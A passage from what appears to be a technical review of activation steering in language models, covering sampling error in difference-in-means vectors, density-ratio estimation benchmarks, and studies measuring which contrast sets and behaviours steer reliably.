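where $m$ is the average variance per coordinate. At $w = 1$ the discriminant direction $\hat\Sigma^{-1}s$ is the difference in means, and as $w$ approaches 0 it approaches Fisher's direction. The estimator of Ledoit and Wolf, which *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes, chooses

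$$w = \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

Here $\beta^2$ is the expected squared error of $S$, and $\alpha^2$ is the squared distance between the true covariance and $mI$. This weight minimises the expected squared error of the combined matrix. In the example with 100 noisy directions, it is about 0.68 with 50 examples per side and 0.29 with 250. A smaller contrast set therefore gets a larger weight, which moves the direction closer to the plain difference in means.

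In practice, $\alpha^2$ and $\beta^2$ must also be estimated. *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) recommends some regularisation even when the examples slightly outnumber the dimensions, and notes that methods that adjust each eigenvalue separately can improve on this linear mixture. The weight that gives the most accurate covariance matrix may not give the best steering direction.

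*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* found that, with 128 examples per class, the plain difference in means generally steered better than a regularised discriminant direction. The paper attributes this to the much larger samples needed to estimate a covariance matrix. The experiment used one fixed, small amount of regularisation, so stronger shrinkage might have closed the gap. Sampling error also may not be the whole explanation, since even the exact discriminant direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ can steer worse than the exact mean difference $\delta$.

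### A theorem on concept activation vectors

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered unstable directions before steering became common. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction that a linear classifier finds when it separates activations of a concept, such as "striped", from activations of random inputs. A different random sample gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau work out how quickly this variation shrinks as the random sample grows in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2026).

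They hold the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. For a logistic classifier with a penalty on its weights, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0,V),$$

where $\beta_N$ is the fitted vector, $\beta_\infty$ its limit and $V$ a fixed covariance matrix. Under a further technical condition, the variance of the vector, summed over coordinates, therefore falls in proportion to $1/N$. The proof requires the random examples to surround the concept mean on all sides and to have few extreme values. It also assumes, without proving it, that $\beta_N$ settles on a fixed limit.

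For the difference in means, the total variance is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)/N$ under almost no assumptions, where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the random examples. This is one of the two terms in the alignment formula. The other doesn't appear here because the theorem treats the concept examples as fixed.

The missing term matters when concept examples are scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a widely used collection of image concepts has about 50 examples per concept. In the isotropic example, 50 concept examples and 50 random ones give a cosine of 0.42 with the true direction. Unlimited random examples would eliminate the variation that the theorem measures, but the cosine would rise only to 0.55, because the vector would still depend on the mean of those 50 concept examples rather than the population mean. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of concept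 examples and find that larger concept sets also make the vector more stable.

The main experiments used between 10 and 300 random examples ($N$) and computed 50 vectors at each size. They covered images, tables, text (including SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model) and combined image-text models. Variability fell roughly as $1/N$ throughout, most closely for the difference in means, but it did not always approach zero. For logistic vectors in one layer of the image-text model CLIP, the fitted curve was $6.72/N + 0.079$. At $N = 300$ the constant is more than three times the declining term, so more random examples would reduce variability little.

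Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference in means for steering, with as many examples as resources allow, because it was the most stable method for a given amount of computation. They state that stability doesn't establish which method works best in practice. Stronger regularisation also reduced variability in their tests, but it shortens the vector, which lowers the total variance even if the vector's direction is no more accurate.

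Scores that count the signs of a vector's effects can stay noisy after the vector has converged. The standard CAV score is the share of inputs for which moving along the vector raises the model's score for a class. Its variance often stopped falling as $N$ grew, because effects near zero kept changing sign. The share of anti-steerable inputs also counts signs, so it could fluctuate between contrast sets in the same way if steering barely affects many inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging the score over $k$ independent vectors makes its variance fall as $1/k$.

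## Simulations in which the true ratio is known

In a simulation, researchers choose both distributions, so they can calculate the true density ratio exactly and check estimates against it. They can't do this with real activations, because the true ratio is unknown. Simulations have revealed large errors in standard estimators and helped researchers develop several corrections. But most of these tests measure errors in the ratio's value, whereas steering depends mostly on its gradient.

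### Where a single classifier fails

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, used two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The log ratio of these curves is $b - wx^2$. They fixed $b$ at its true value, so the classifier had to learn only $w$. With 10,000 samples, its estimate was still far off.

This happens because no data fall between the two sets of samples. Among 10,000 draws from the wide curve, the closest to the centre is typically about 0.0001 away, a hundred times further out than a typical draw from the narrow curve. Values of $w$ that differ a hundredfold therefore all classify the samples almost perfectly. Error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

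Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers usually become unreliable once the KL divergence passes about 20 nats. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the divergence in their one-dimensional test is 13.3 nats.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* has an example closer to steering, in which two Gaussians with identity covariance differ in their means, (0,0) and (3,3). A classifier's log ratios were noticeably inaccurate. As with the bell curves at 5 and −5, the cause is that the fitted slope has no upper limit when the samples are separated. For curves centred at $m$ and $-m$, the paper gives a probability of at least $1 - ne^{-m^2/2}$ that all $n$ samples from the right-hand curve are positive, which is 99.9% for $m = 5$ and $n = 250$.

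This failure does reach the gradient, which steering uses, but in one dimension it affects only the gradient's length.

### Bridges and their weak point

Telescoping, the repair that Rhodes and colleagues proposed, replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. An ordinary contrast set has no intermediate examples, but the method makes them by mixing. It pairs a random sample $x_0$ from one distribution with a random sample $x_m$ from the other and forms

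$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\,x_0 + \alpha_k x_m,$$

where $\alpha_k$ rises from 0 to 1 in steps. Each step gives a new dataset, and a classifier learns the ratio between each dataset and the next. When we multiply these ratios, the intermediate densities cancel:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

In the one-dimensional test, telescoping with 100 samples beat a single classifier with 100,000.

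The product uses every classifier's output at the same $x$, but each classifier was trained on only two neighbouring datasets. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch but saw no harm from it in their experiments. They later co-wrote *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy using Multinomial Logistic Regression* with Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), which shows clear harm from it. One distribution had mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. With three intermediate datasets, all four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions, but they and their product were clearly wrong on samples from the two original distributions.

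Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to tell all the datasets apart. It gives dataset $c$ a score $h_c(x)$, and the log ratio of the first two datasets is $h_1(x)-h_2(x)$. Every score depends on samples from every dataset, so the estimate covers any region where at least one of them has data. The extra datasets don't have to form a chain, and in one dimension a single heavy-tailed distribution covering both originals was enough.

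*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the pooled samples to a standard Gaussian, then estimates the ratio in the new coordinates. The map rescales both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. In the two-dimensional test this made the estimates more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map can't bring two distributions closer together and can only change the form of their difference, for example from a gap in means to a difference in shape.

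They compared all four methods on Gaussians. The table gives estimates of the KL divergence in nats.

| Test | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Feature map | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, different means | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 14.9 | 203.3 |
| 40 dimensions, equal means | 20 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 18.8 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 13.9 | 120.0 |
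| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 9.2 | 87.8 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 10.5 | 217.1 |

The single classifier's estimate never exceeds 29 nats, however large the true value. Telescoping works well in 320 dimensions when the means are equal but badly when they differ, as they are meant to in a contrast set. The multinomial method is much better, but its 20-nat error in the third row still multiplies a typical ratio by about 485 million.

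The difference in means does not have this problem. In the last row, the means differ by 1 in every coordinate. With 250 samples per side, the alignment formula for sampling error gives a cosine of 0.996 between the estimated and true differences.

### Comparing with a mixture

Another repair changes the quantity to estimate. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, compare one density with the average of both:

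$$\tilde r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\tfrac12 p(x)+\tfrac12 q(x)} = \frac{2r(x)}{1+r(x)}.$$

This relative ratio always lies between 0 and 2, even where $q$ is zero. With 1,000 samples from each of two bell curves, a small network's estimates of the relative ratio were more stable than its estimates of the ordinary ratio as the curves moved apart. Errors remained where data were sparse, and the results depended on how quickly the network's output levelled off near 0 and 2.

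The bound helps in estimating the ratio's values but hardly helps in estimating its gradients. For the bell curves at 1 and −1, the ordinary ratio at $x = 3$ is 403 and the relative ratio is 1.995. An estimate of 1.990 looks accurate, but it converts back to an ordinary ratio of 199. The relative ratio also has a slope of only 0.01 at this point, while the log ratio has a slope of 2, so a tiny ripple in the fitted curve could reverse the direction of steering.

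### Paths, secants and flows

If the number of bridges goes to infinity, the sum of their log ratios becomes an integral:

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

The quantity inside the integral, the time score, is the rate at which the log density at $x$ changes as one distribution turns into the other. It usually has no formula. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) therefore conditions on one data point at a time. The path to a single point can be Gaussian, so its time score has a formula, and a network trained on these single-point time scores learns the time score of the whole path.

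One test of the method used Gaussians whose means were 4 apart in every coordinate, so the KL divergence grew by 8 nats with each added dimension. After the same number of training steps, the method had a smaller squared error in the log ratio than the earlier time-score method, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment*, avoid computing the integral at the time of use by training a network to predict the average time score over an interval, which they call a secant. Training starts with short intervals and lengthens them, because the target for a long interval depends on the network's own derivative, which is noisy at first. They tested the method by estimating mutual information, which measures the dependence between two sets of variables and equals an average log ratio.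 When the true values were 10, 20, 30 and 40 nats, in 40, 80, 120 and 160 dimensions respectively, one version with ten network evaluations estimated 11.1, 20.9, 30.2 and 40.7 nats.

The same network failed badly under other training settings. When it was trained only on zero-length intervals, with time points drawn uniformly, it estimated 102.8 nats when the true value was 30. The standard deviation over five seeds was 0.04, so repeating the run with different seeds would not have revealed the error.

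In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) train a model that turns Gaussian noise into samples from either distribution, depending on a label, instead of building a path between the two. At the noise end, the two versions are identical, so the log ratio is zero. To find the log ratio at a data point, they trace the point back to noise and add up the changes in the ratio's log along the way.

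On Gaussians in up to 30 dimensions, this gave smaller squared errors than the path methods. The same paper also includes a standard mutual information test with 100,000 samples per distribution. The table gives the average absolute error in nats, and its results for the flow method use the version that adds noise along the path.

| Dimensions | Earlier time-score method | Conditional paths | Flow-based |
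|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 320 | 3.55 | 2.15 | 1.16 |

The method's theory assumes that the two distributions have the same support. Antipov and colleagues warn that the calculation can become unstable when the distributions overlap little, particularly in many dimensions. They also derive a bound that favours paths through regions where both distributions have plenty of data.

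### A method that returns a displacement

Liu's Stein displacement fields come closer to what steering needs, because one fit gives both a ratio and a direction in which to move each point. The method requires samples from $p$ and the gradient of $\log q$. It looks for a vector field $v$ such that

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \approx -\left(\nabla\log q(x)^\top v(x) + \nabla\cdot v(x)\right) + C,$$

where $\nabla\cdot v$ measures how much the field spreads out at $x$. If the fit is exact, moving every point of $q$ a short way along $v$ brings $q$ closer to $p$.

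For Gaussian activations with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, let $q$ be the negative distribution and $v$ the constant field $s = \mu_+-\mu_-$. The right-hand side is then $(x-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}s + C$, which is exactly the log ratio. Its gradient is the discriminant direction $\Sigma^{-1}s$, and the displacement is $s$, the vector that CAA adds, so one fit gives both vectors.

We don't know $\nabla\log q$ for real activations, so we would have to estimate it or assume that $q$ has a form such as a Gaussian. Liu also warns that very flexible fields can make the ratio unstable in high dimensions. His experiments measure the quality of corrected samples and the recovery of hidden signals, so they don't show how accurate the ratio is.

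One of those experiments resembles steering on unfamiliar inputs. Liu corrected a sampler using data from only part of the input range, then measured how well a classifier could tell its output from reference samples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart. Discriminator guidance, which follows the gradient of a classifier's log ratio, improved the score from 0.632 to 0.607 on the covered inputs but worsened it from 0.638 to 0.859 on the uncovered ones. Liu's method improved both, to 0.590 and 0.598. Discriminator guidance also ran an extra random sampling procedure, so its gradient may not be the only cause of the worse score.

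### Values are not gradients

| Study | What its tests score |
|---|---|
| Rhodes and colleagues | One coefficient of the log ratio; mutual information |
| *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* | Log ratios in two dimensions; mutual information |
| Srivastava and colleagues | KL divergence; mutual information |
| Xu and colleagues | Ratios on a one-dimensional grid; distance between distributions |
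| Yu and colleagues | Squared error of the log ratio; mutual information |
| Chen and colleagues | Mutual information |
| Antipov and colleagues | Squared error of the log ratio; mutual information |
| Liu | Quality of corrected samples; recovery of hidden signals |

Of these measures, only the coefficient in Rhodes and colleagues' one-dimensional test determines the gradient. The time score does not, because it is a derivative along the path and not with respect to the activation.

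An estimate of the log ratio can be accurate even when its gradient is far off. Suppose the true log ratio is $2x$ and the estimate is $2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The estimate is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −8 and 12. An estimate that is 50 nats too high everywhere, on the other hand, has exactly the right gradient. We therefore can't use the errors in the tables to judge how well ODESteer, which follows a fitted gradient, would steer.

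The standard mutual information test is also limited because both distributions have mean zero. CAA's true vector would therefore be zero, so the test covers only the curved part of the log ratio, which CAA ignores.

The simulations also have far more data per dimension than steering does. In 320 dimensions, Antipov and colleagues had about 310 samples per dimension on each side. Braun's 250 pairs at $d = 4{,}096$ provide 0.06 per dimension, about 5,000 times fewer. An attention head with 128 outputs, the kind that ITI probes, is within the simulated range of dimensions, but its contrast set is still far smaller than the simulated samples. Mixing samples to build bridges doesn't make up for the shortage, because mixtures of 500 activations stay within the span of those activations, which has at most 500 dimensions.

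Most of the tests also use Gaussians, often with a model that can represent the true log ratio exactly. Srivastava and colleagues tried heavier-tailed distributions with the same quadratic model and still estimated 113.5 nats in 320 dimensions, where the true value was 103.1. This is some evidence that estimates can stay close to the truth when the data aren't Gaussian, but it doesn't show that they do so with small samples.

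### Checks that would work on activations

The relative ratio can be used to measure overlap from samples alone. Xu and colleagues use it to estimate the squared Hellinger distance between $p$ and the equal mixture of $p$ and $q$. This distance is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are identical and about 0.293 when they barely overlap. At the widest separation they tested, with means 8 standard deviations apart, the estimate was almost exactly at that limit.

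For steering, we could compute this value twice, once between positive and negative activations and once between the contrast set and deployment activations. A value near 0.293 in the first comparison is a reason not to trust a fitted ratio, although CAA can tolerate it. In the second comparison, a value that high is a warning for every method. As with any test for overlap, we should use new examples. A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because a poorly trained network can miss a real difference.

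Another option is to compare unrelated estimators. Antipov and colleagues had no true ratios for cells treated with drug combinations, so they checked their average log ratios against a separate classifier's log-odds and found a positive correlation. If two estimators disagreed on activations, at least one would be wrong, an error that running five seeds of the same estimator may not reveal.

Antipov and colleagues planted a known ratio in real data. They sorted 68,000 blood cells into four clusters and randomly labelled each cell "treated" or "control", with probabilities that depended on the cluster. When the imbalance was large, their method gave the correct sign for 98% of cells in the unbalanced clusters.

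We could create a known gradient by collecting activations from varied prompts, choosing a vector $w$, and labeling each activation $a$ positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-w^\top a})$. The log ratio is then $w^\top a$ plus a constant, so its gradient is $w$ whatever the distribution of the activations. Fitting a probe or ODESteer to 250 examples per label would show how much of $w$ it recovers at full dimension. A longer $w$ makes the labels less random and reduces the overlap between the two sets, so we could measure how the estimate degrades as $w$ grows. If the activations are Gaussian, CAA should find the direction $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$.

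## Measurements of real contrast sets

We can't check an estimated density ratio on real activations, but we can measure how well a vector steers and compare that with properties of the contrast set used to compute it. Braun did this for 36 behaviours, and published part of the work with colleagues in 2025. The behaviours range from interest in music to willingness to manipulate people, and each has 1,000 questions with two possible answers. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions, using Llama 2-7B-Chat throughout.

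### How often steering backfires

About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. A vector with no systematic effect would make about 50% of inputs anti-steerable, because small random changes in the logits are as likely to be negative as positive. The vectors for the worst behaviours were therefore closer to having no systematic effect than to having the opposite of the intended effect.

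For the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. Increases of this size multiply the odds of the matching answer by about 8 to 23. Even in this group, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs. For the six least steerable behaviours, some prompt formats gave a negative average effect.

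Braun tested seven contrast-set formats, built from combinations of an answer appended to the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no format steered clearly better than the others.

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can work equally well because the test measures only one consequence of steering. Let $g$ be the direction in activation space that raises the matching answer's logit fastest relative to the other answer's. For small shifts, only a vector's component along $g$ affects the score. Two vectors of equal length that each have a cosine of 0.3 with $g$ therefore change the score by the same amount. If they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.09.

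Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix it, because behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with all of them. For many pairs of formats, the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8. Across individual inputs, however, the correlations were much more mixed, and the format with only worked examples was negatively correlated with many of the others. Different formats therefore failed on different inputs, which suggests that the training data do matter to some extent. All seven formats also used the same questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about contrast sets with different content.

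### Testing stability

In Braun's resampling test, which made 25 random draws at each subset size, most behaviours passed a cosine of 0.9 with the 500-pair reference at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The reference contains the subsets, and we can calculate how much this inflates the scores. Suppose the activation differences were pure noise, with an expected squared length of $V$ each. The average of $m$ differences has an expected squared length of $V/m$, and the average of all $N$ has $V/N$. In many dimensions, the subset is almost perpendicular to the pairs left out of it, so the dot product between the two averages comes only from the shared pairs and is about $V/N$. The cosine is then

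$$\frac{V/N}{\sqrt{(V/m)(V/N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

Pure noise scores 0.45 with 100 of the 500 pairs and 0.55 with 150. It would have scored 1 if the subsets had grown to include all 500 pairs.

The observed values are well above these, so most of the vectors do contain a reproducible direction. We can also correct for the shared pairs. If the true mean difference is $\delta$ and each pair adds independent noise with expected squared length $V$, the expected cosine is about

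$$\sqrt{\frac{1+x/N}{1+x/m}}, \qquad x = \frac{V}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies that $x$ is about 31. Two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.76, while a vector from the 250 pairs that Braun used for steering would have a cosine of 0.94 with the population direction. Most behaviours scored above 0.9, so the flaw in the test doesn't overturn its result for them. The flaw matters more for a behaviour that scores 0.6 at 100 pairs, which is not far above the score that noise alone would produce.

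A better check is to split the 500 pairs randomly into two halves and compare the vectors computed from each, because noise alone would give an average similarity of zero. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

Each half contains only 250 pairs, so the cosine $c$ between the two halves' vectors understates the stability of a vector from all 500. Psychologists have the same problem when they split a questionnaire in two to test its reliability. They correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2c/(1+c)$, which *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) describes. For steering, the formula estimates the cosine between two vectors from separate sets of 500 pairs. If the halves' vectors have a cosine of 0.8, the estimate is 0.89.

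*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses split halves to set a ceiling on the cosine between two directions. If each direction has a cosine of only 0.7 with itself across halves, a cosine of 0.65 between the two is about as high as we could expect, so they may be the same direction despite the apparent difference. Sampling error at 250 pairs is far too small to explain the cosine of 0.07 between Braun's prompt formats, so the variation between those formats is real.

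Random halves of a dataset can still share a confound. If the same ten people recorded every example, both halves contain all ten voices, so it is better to put five speakers in each half. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* split its data by speaker to test emotion directions in a speech model. It also measured each emotion's margin, which is the cosine between that emotion's directions from the two halves minus its cosine with the nearest other emotion. "Happy" had a cosine of 0.60 with itself across the halves and 0.59 with "surprise", a margin of 0.01. "Sad" had a margin of 0.58. The margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. For language models, the equivalent would be to split by topic or question template, then compare the vector with vectors for related behaviours.

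### Directional agreement

A mean difference can be stable even when the individual differences point in many directions. Braun measured directional agreement as the average cosine between the differences and their mean, and found that behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. For the least steerable behaviours, many differences were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

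When differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, so their average, the steering vector, is shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The differences varied in length by a similar proportion in both groups, so Braun attributes unreliable steering to inconsistent directions rather than inconsistent lengths.

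These ratios give another estimate of sampling error. If differences are $R$ times as long as the vector, $x$ is roughly $R^2-1$. With 250 pairs, a ratio of 2 gives $x = 3$ and a cosine of 0.99 between the vector and the population direction, while a ratio of 4 gives $x = 15$ and a cosine of 0.97. Collecting more pairs would barely change either vector, even though only one of the two behaviours steers well. A behaviour with a much higher ratio could still benefit from more data.

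Directional agreement is less useful for comparing different kinds of contrast set. With an instruction added and no answer appended, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours. These formats had much higher agreement than the standard one but didn't steer better. Their agreement is probably high because every positive prompt for a behaviour begins with the same instruction and every negative prompt with its opposite. The difference between those two instructions therefore appears in every pair, even if it has little to do with how the model answers an ordinary question.

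### Separation along the steering direction

Braun's other predictor is the discriminability index $d'$. To compute it, we project every activation onto the line through the two means, then divide the gap between the means by the typical spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(v_++v_-)}}.$$

Here $m_\pm$ and $v_\pm$ are the means and variances of the projected positive and negative activations. The bell curves at 1 and −1 have $d' = 2$, and those at 5 and −5 have $d' = 10$. Unlike classification accuracy, $d'$ keeps rising after the sets have stopped overlapping.

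Behaviours with a higher $d'$ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. For the most steerable behaviours, the positive and negative activations did not overlap along the line, although this lack of overlap makes density ratios hard to estimate.

If the projected positive and negative activations are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations, so the earlier sample sizes for importance sampling apply along the line. Adding the difference in means moves each negative activation by this distance. The last column gives the share of negative activations that this shift moves from the negative side of the midpoint to the positive side.

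| $d'$ | KL divergence (nats) | Approximate sample size for importance sampling | Carried across the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 68% |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 6 | 18 | 66 million | 99.7% |

A gap that is wide compared with the spread raises both the required sample size and the share carried across the midpoint. Braun's results are therefore consistent with the statistics, because a wide gap makes the ratio hard to estimate but not the difference in means. With 250 examples per side, the standard error of the gap is about 9% of its size at $d' = 1$ and 1.5% at $d' = 6$. Wide separation may also indicate that the model represents the behaviour clearly, which would help steering for reasons unrelated to estimation. But crossing the midpoint doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour, because later layers may not use position along this line.

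Braun used the same activations to compute both the steering vector and $d'$, which inflates $d'$. With 500 independent examples per side, pure noise spread equally over 4,096 dimensions would give a $d'$ of about 4, and noise with a participation ratio of 195 would give about 0.9. Matched pairs reduce this false separation, but we can't tell by how much without new examples.

A held-out version would compute the vector from 250 pairs and project the other 250 onto it. This would show whether the weakly separated behaviours are separated at all, and whether a particular value of $d'$ could serve as a cutoff for rejecting a contrast set. The ranking of behaviours might change little, since they all have the same number of examples and sampling error inflates every $d'$. The clinical study does a version of this test by projecting the activations of unseen patients onto a direction from the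 training patients and measuring how well the projections rank the unseen patients.

Braun also measured separation along directions from a logistic probe and from linear discriminant analysis. Even the less steerable behaviours showed little or no overlap along these directions. This is expected, because 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions are usually separable whatever their labels. Separation along the discriminant direction did not correlate significantly with separation along the difference in means, which Braun takes as a sign of complex geometry. Overfitting would also explain this, and held-out examples could distinguish the two explanations.

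### The answer tokens

The two prompts in each standard pair end in different tokens ("A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No"), so their activations would differ even if the model had no representation of the behaviour. Some of the separation between positive and negative activations may therefore come from the tokens.

Balancing the answer tokens helps. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which answer matched the behaviour, but still found some answers easier to steer towards than others. Suppose the behaviour contributes a vector $b$ to every difference, and the answer letters contribute a perpendicular vector that is $t$ when the matching answer is B and $-t$ when it is A. If B matches in exactly half the questions, the letters cancel and the average is $b$, but if B matches in 70% of them, the average is $b + 0.4t$.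 When $t$ is three times as long as $b$, that average is about 50 degrees away from $b$, however many pairs we collect.

Even with perfect balancing, each individual difference still contains a contribution from the answer letters. If $t$ is three times as long as $b$, every difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with the average, although the behaviour contributes the same vector each time. Low directional agreement can therefore mean that the model represents the behaviour inconsistently, as Braun suggests, or consistently but weakly compared with the answer token.

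The stability results weakly suggest the second possibility. For one of the least steerable behaviours, vectors from small subsets in the standard format had an average cosine of 0.19 with the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Errors spread over thousands of dimensions would give nearly the same low cosine every time. For the spread to be this large, some subsets must produce vectors that point almost opposite to the reference, which happens when one strong direction changes sign between subsets. A chance surplus of one answer token would cause these sign changes. When Braun replaced the appended answer with an instruction, the average cosine for the same behaviour was 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

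The vectors contain more than answer tokens. Panickssery and colleagues compared theirs with activations from ordinary text. The words "just a small one now" had a positive component along the myopia vector, and phrases such as "I cannot help" had one along the refusal vector. Vectors from Braun's formats without an appended answer steered about as well as those from the standard format, so steering doesn't require the difference in answer tokens.

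We can remove the effect of the answer letter by using only activations recorded at "B" and comparing questions where B matches the behaviour with questions where it doesn't. The letter then can't explain any separation between the two groups. But the groups contain different questions, so we lose the benefit of matched pairs. If the separation disappears in this comparison, the original $d'$ was probably measuring the answer token.

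*AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax and framing as well as in tokens, and that the resulting direction may encode these artifacts. If such a difference appears in every pair, it raises stability, directional agreement and $d'$, so all three can be high for a vector that represents the wrong thing.

### Newer models and open-ended text

Braun's measurements come from one model, released in 2023, and from questions with two possible answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. They computed the vector and the predictors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other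 half. They defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference with respect to the multiplier $\lambda$.

Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of both sets. Unlike $d'$, it includes variance in every direction. They also tried directional agreement, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity is higher when the two sets stay separable in fewer random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions needed to describe how the differences vary locally.

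| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Same, all models pooled, after removing layer effects |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 |

CAA's success depended only weakly on intrinsic dimension, even though a flexible estimator of the density ratio should do worse as dimension rises. It depended much more on the size of the gap relative to the noise.

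Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. Doubling a vector's length quadruples the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio and roughly doubles the vector's slope, because each unit of $\lambda$ moves the activation twice as far. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the personality datasets, and the full ratio predicted better than either part alone in five of the six models. Braun's finding about anti-steerable inputs also suggests that length doesn't explain the whole correlation, because the sign of an effect depends much less on the vector's length.

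To explain why the predictors work, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known behaviour direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means recovered that direction. The alignment formula for sampling error predicts almost exactly this. With $n$ independent examples per side, it becomes

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{1}{1+1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR})},$$

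where SNR is the population signal-to-noise ratio. In the simulation, the behaviour was the only systematic difference between the two sets, so a precise estimate was bound to be a correct one. In a real contrast set with a confound, the same statistic can be high while the vector points somewhere else.

Bhattarai and Alhanai kept the multiple-choice format, but the evidence from open-ended text is less encouraging. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had another model score the responses. The gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average score, indistinguishable from zero. The type of behaviour mattered more, with personality traits averaging 90.8 out of 100 and imitations of public figures 51.4.

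Bas and Novak's findings don't directly contradict the multiple-choice results. They used the raw gap, without dividing by the spread of the examples, so a large gap could come with a lot of noise. They also scored how strongly the steered responses showed a trait, not how much steering changed it, so a model that was already agreeable would score well on agreeableness even with a useless vector. When they added examples, the raw gap shrank but steering improved. Sampling error would produce that pattern, because it makes a vector from a small contrast set too long and less accurate.

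## Experiments that change the contrast set

Contrast sets for different behaviours differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which property of the data makes steering work. A better test is to alter one contrast set while keeping the model and the behaviour the same. Researchers have done this by adding wrong examples, skewing the topics, changing the number of examples, and weighting some examples more heavily.

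### Wrong examples

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests steering with corrupted contrast sets for six behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and myopic reward. They computed each vector from 800 pairs and tested it on 200 others, using Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Vectors from clean data steered all six behaviours well. They chose the multiplier using the clean vector and kept it fixed, so corruption that shortened a vector also weakened its steering effect.

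Steering usually survived errors in 10 to 20% of the pairs. What happened beyond that depended on the kind of error.

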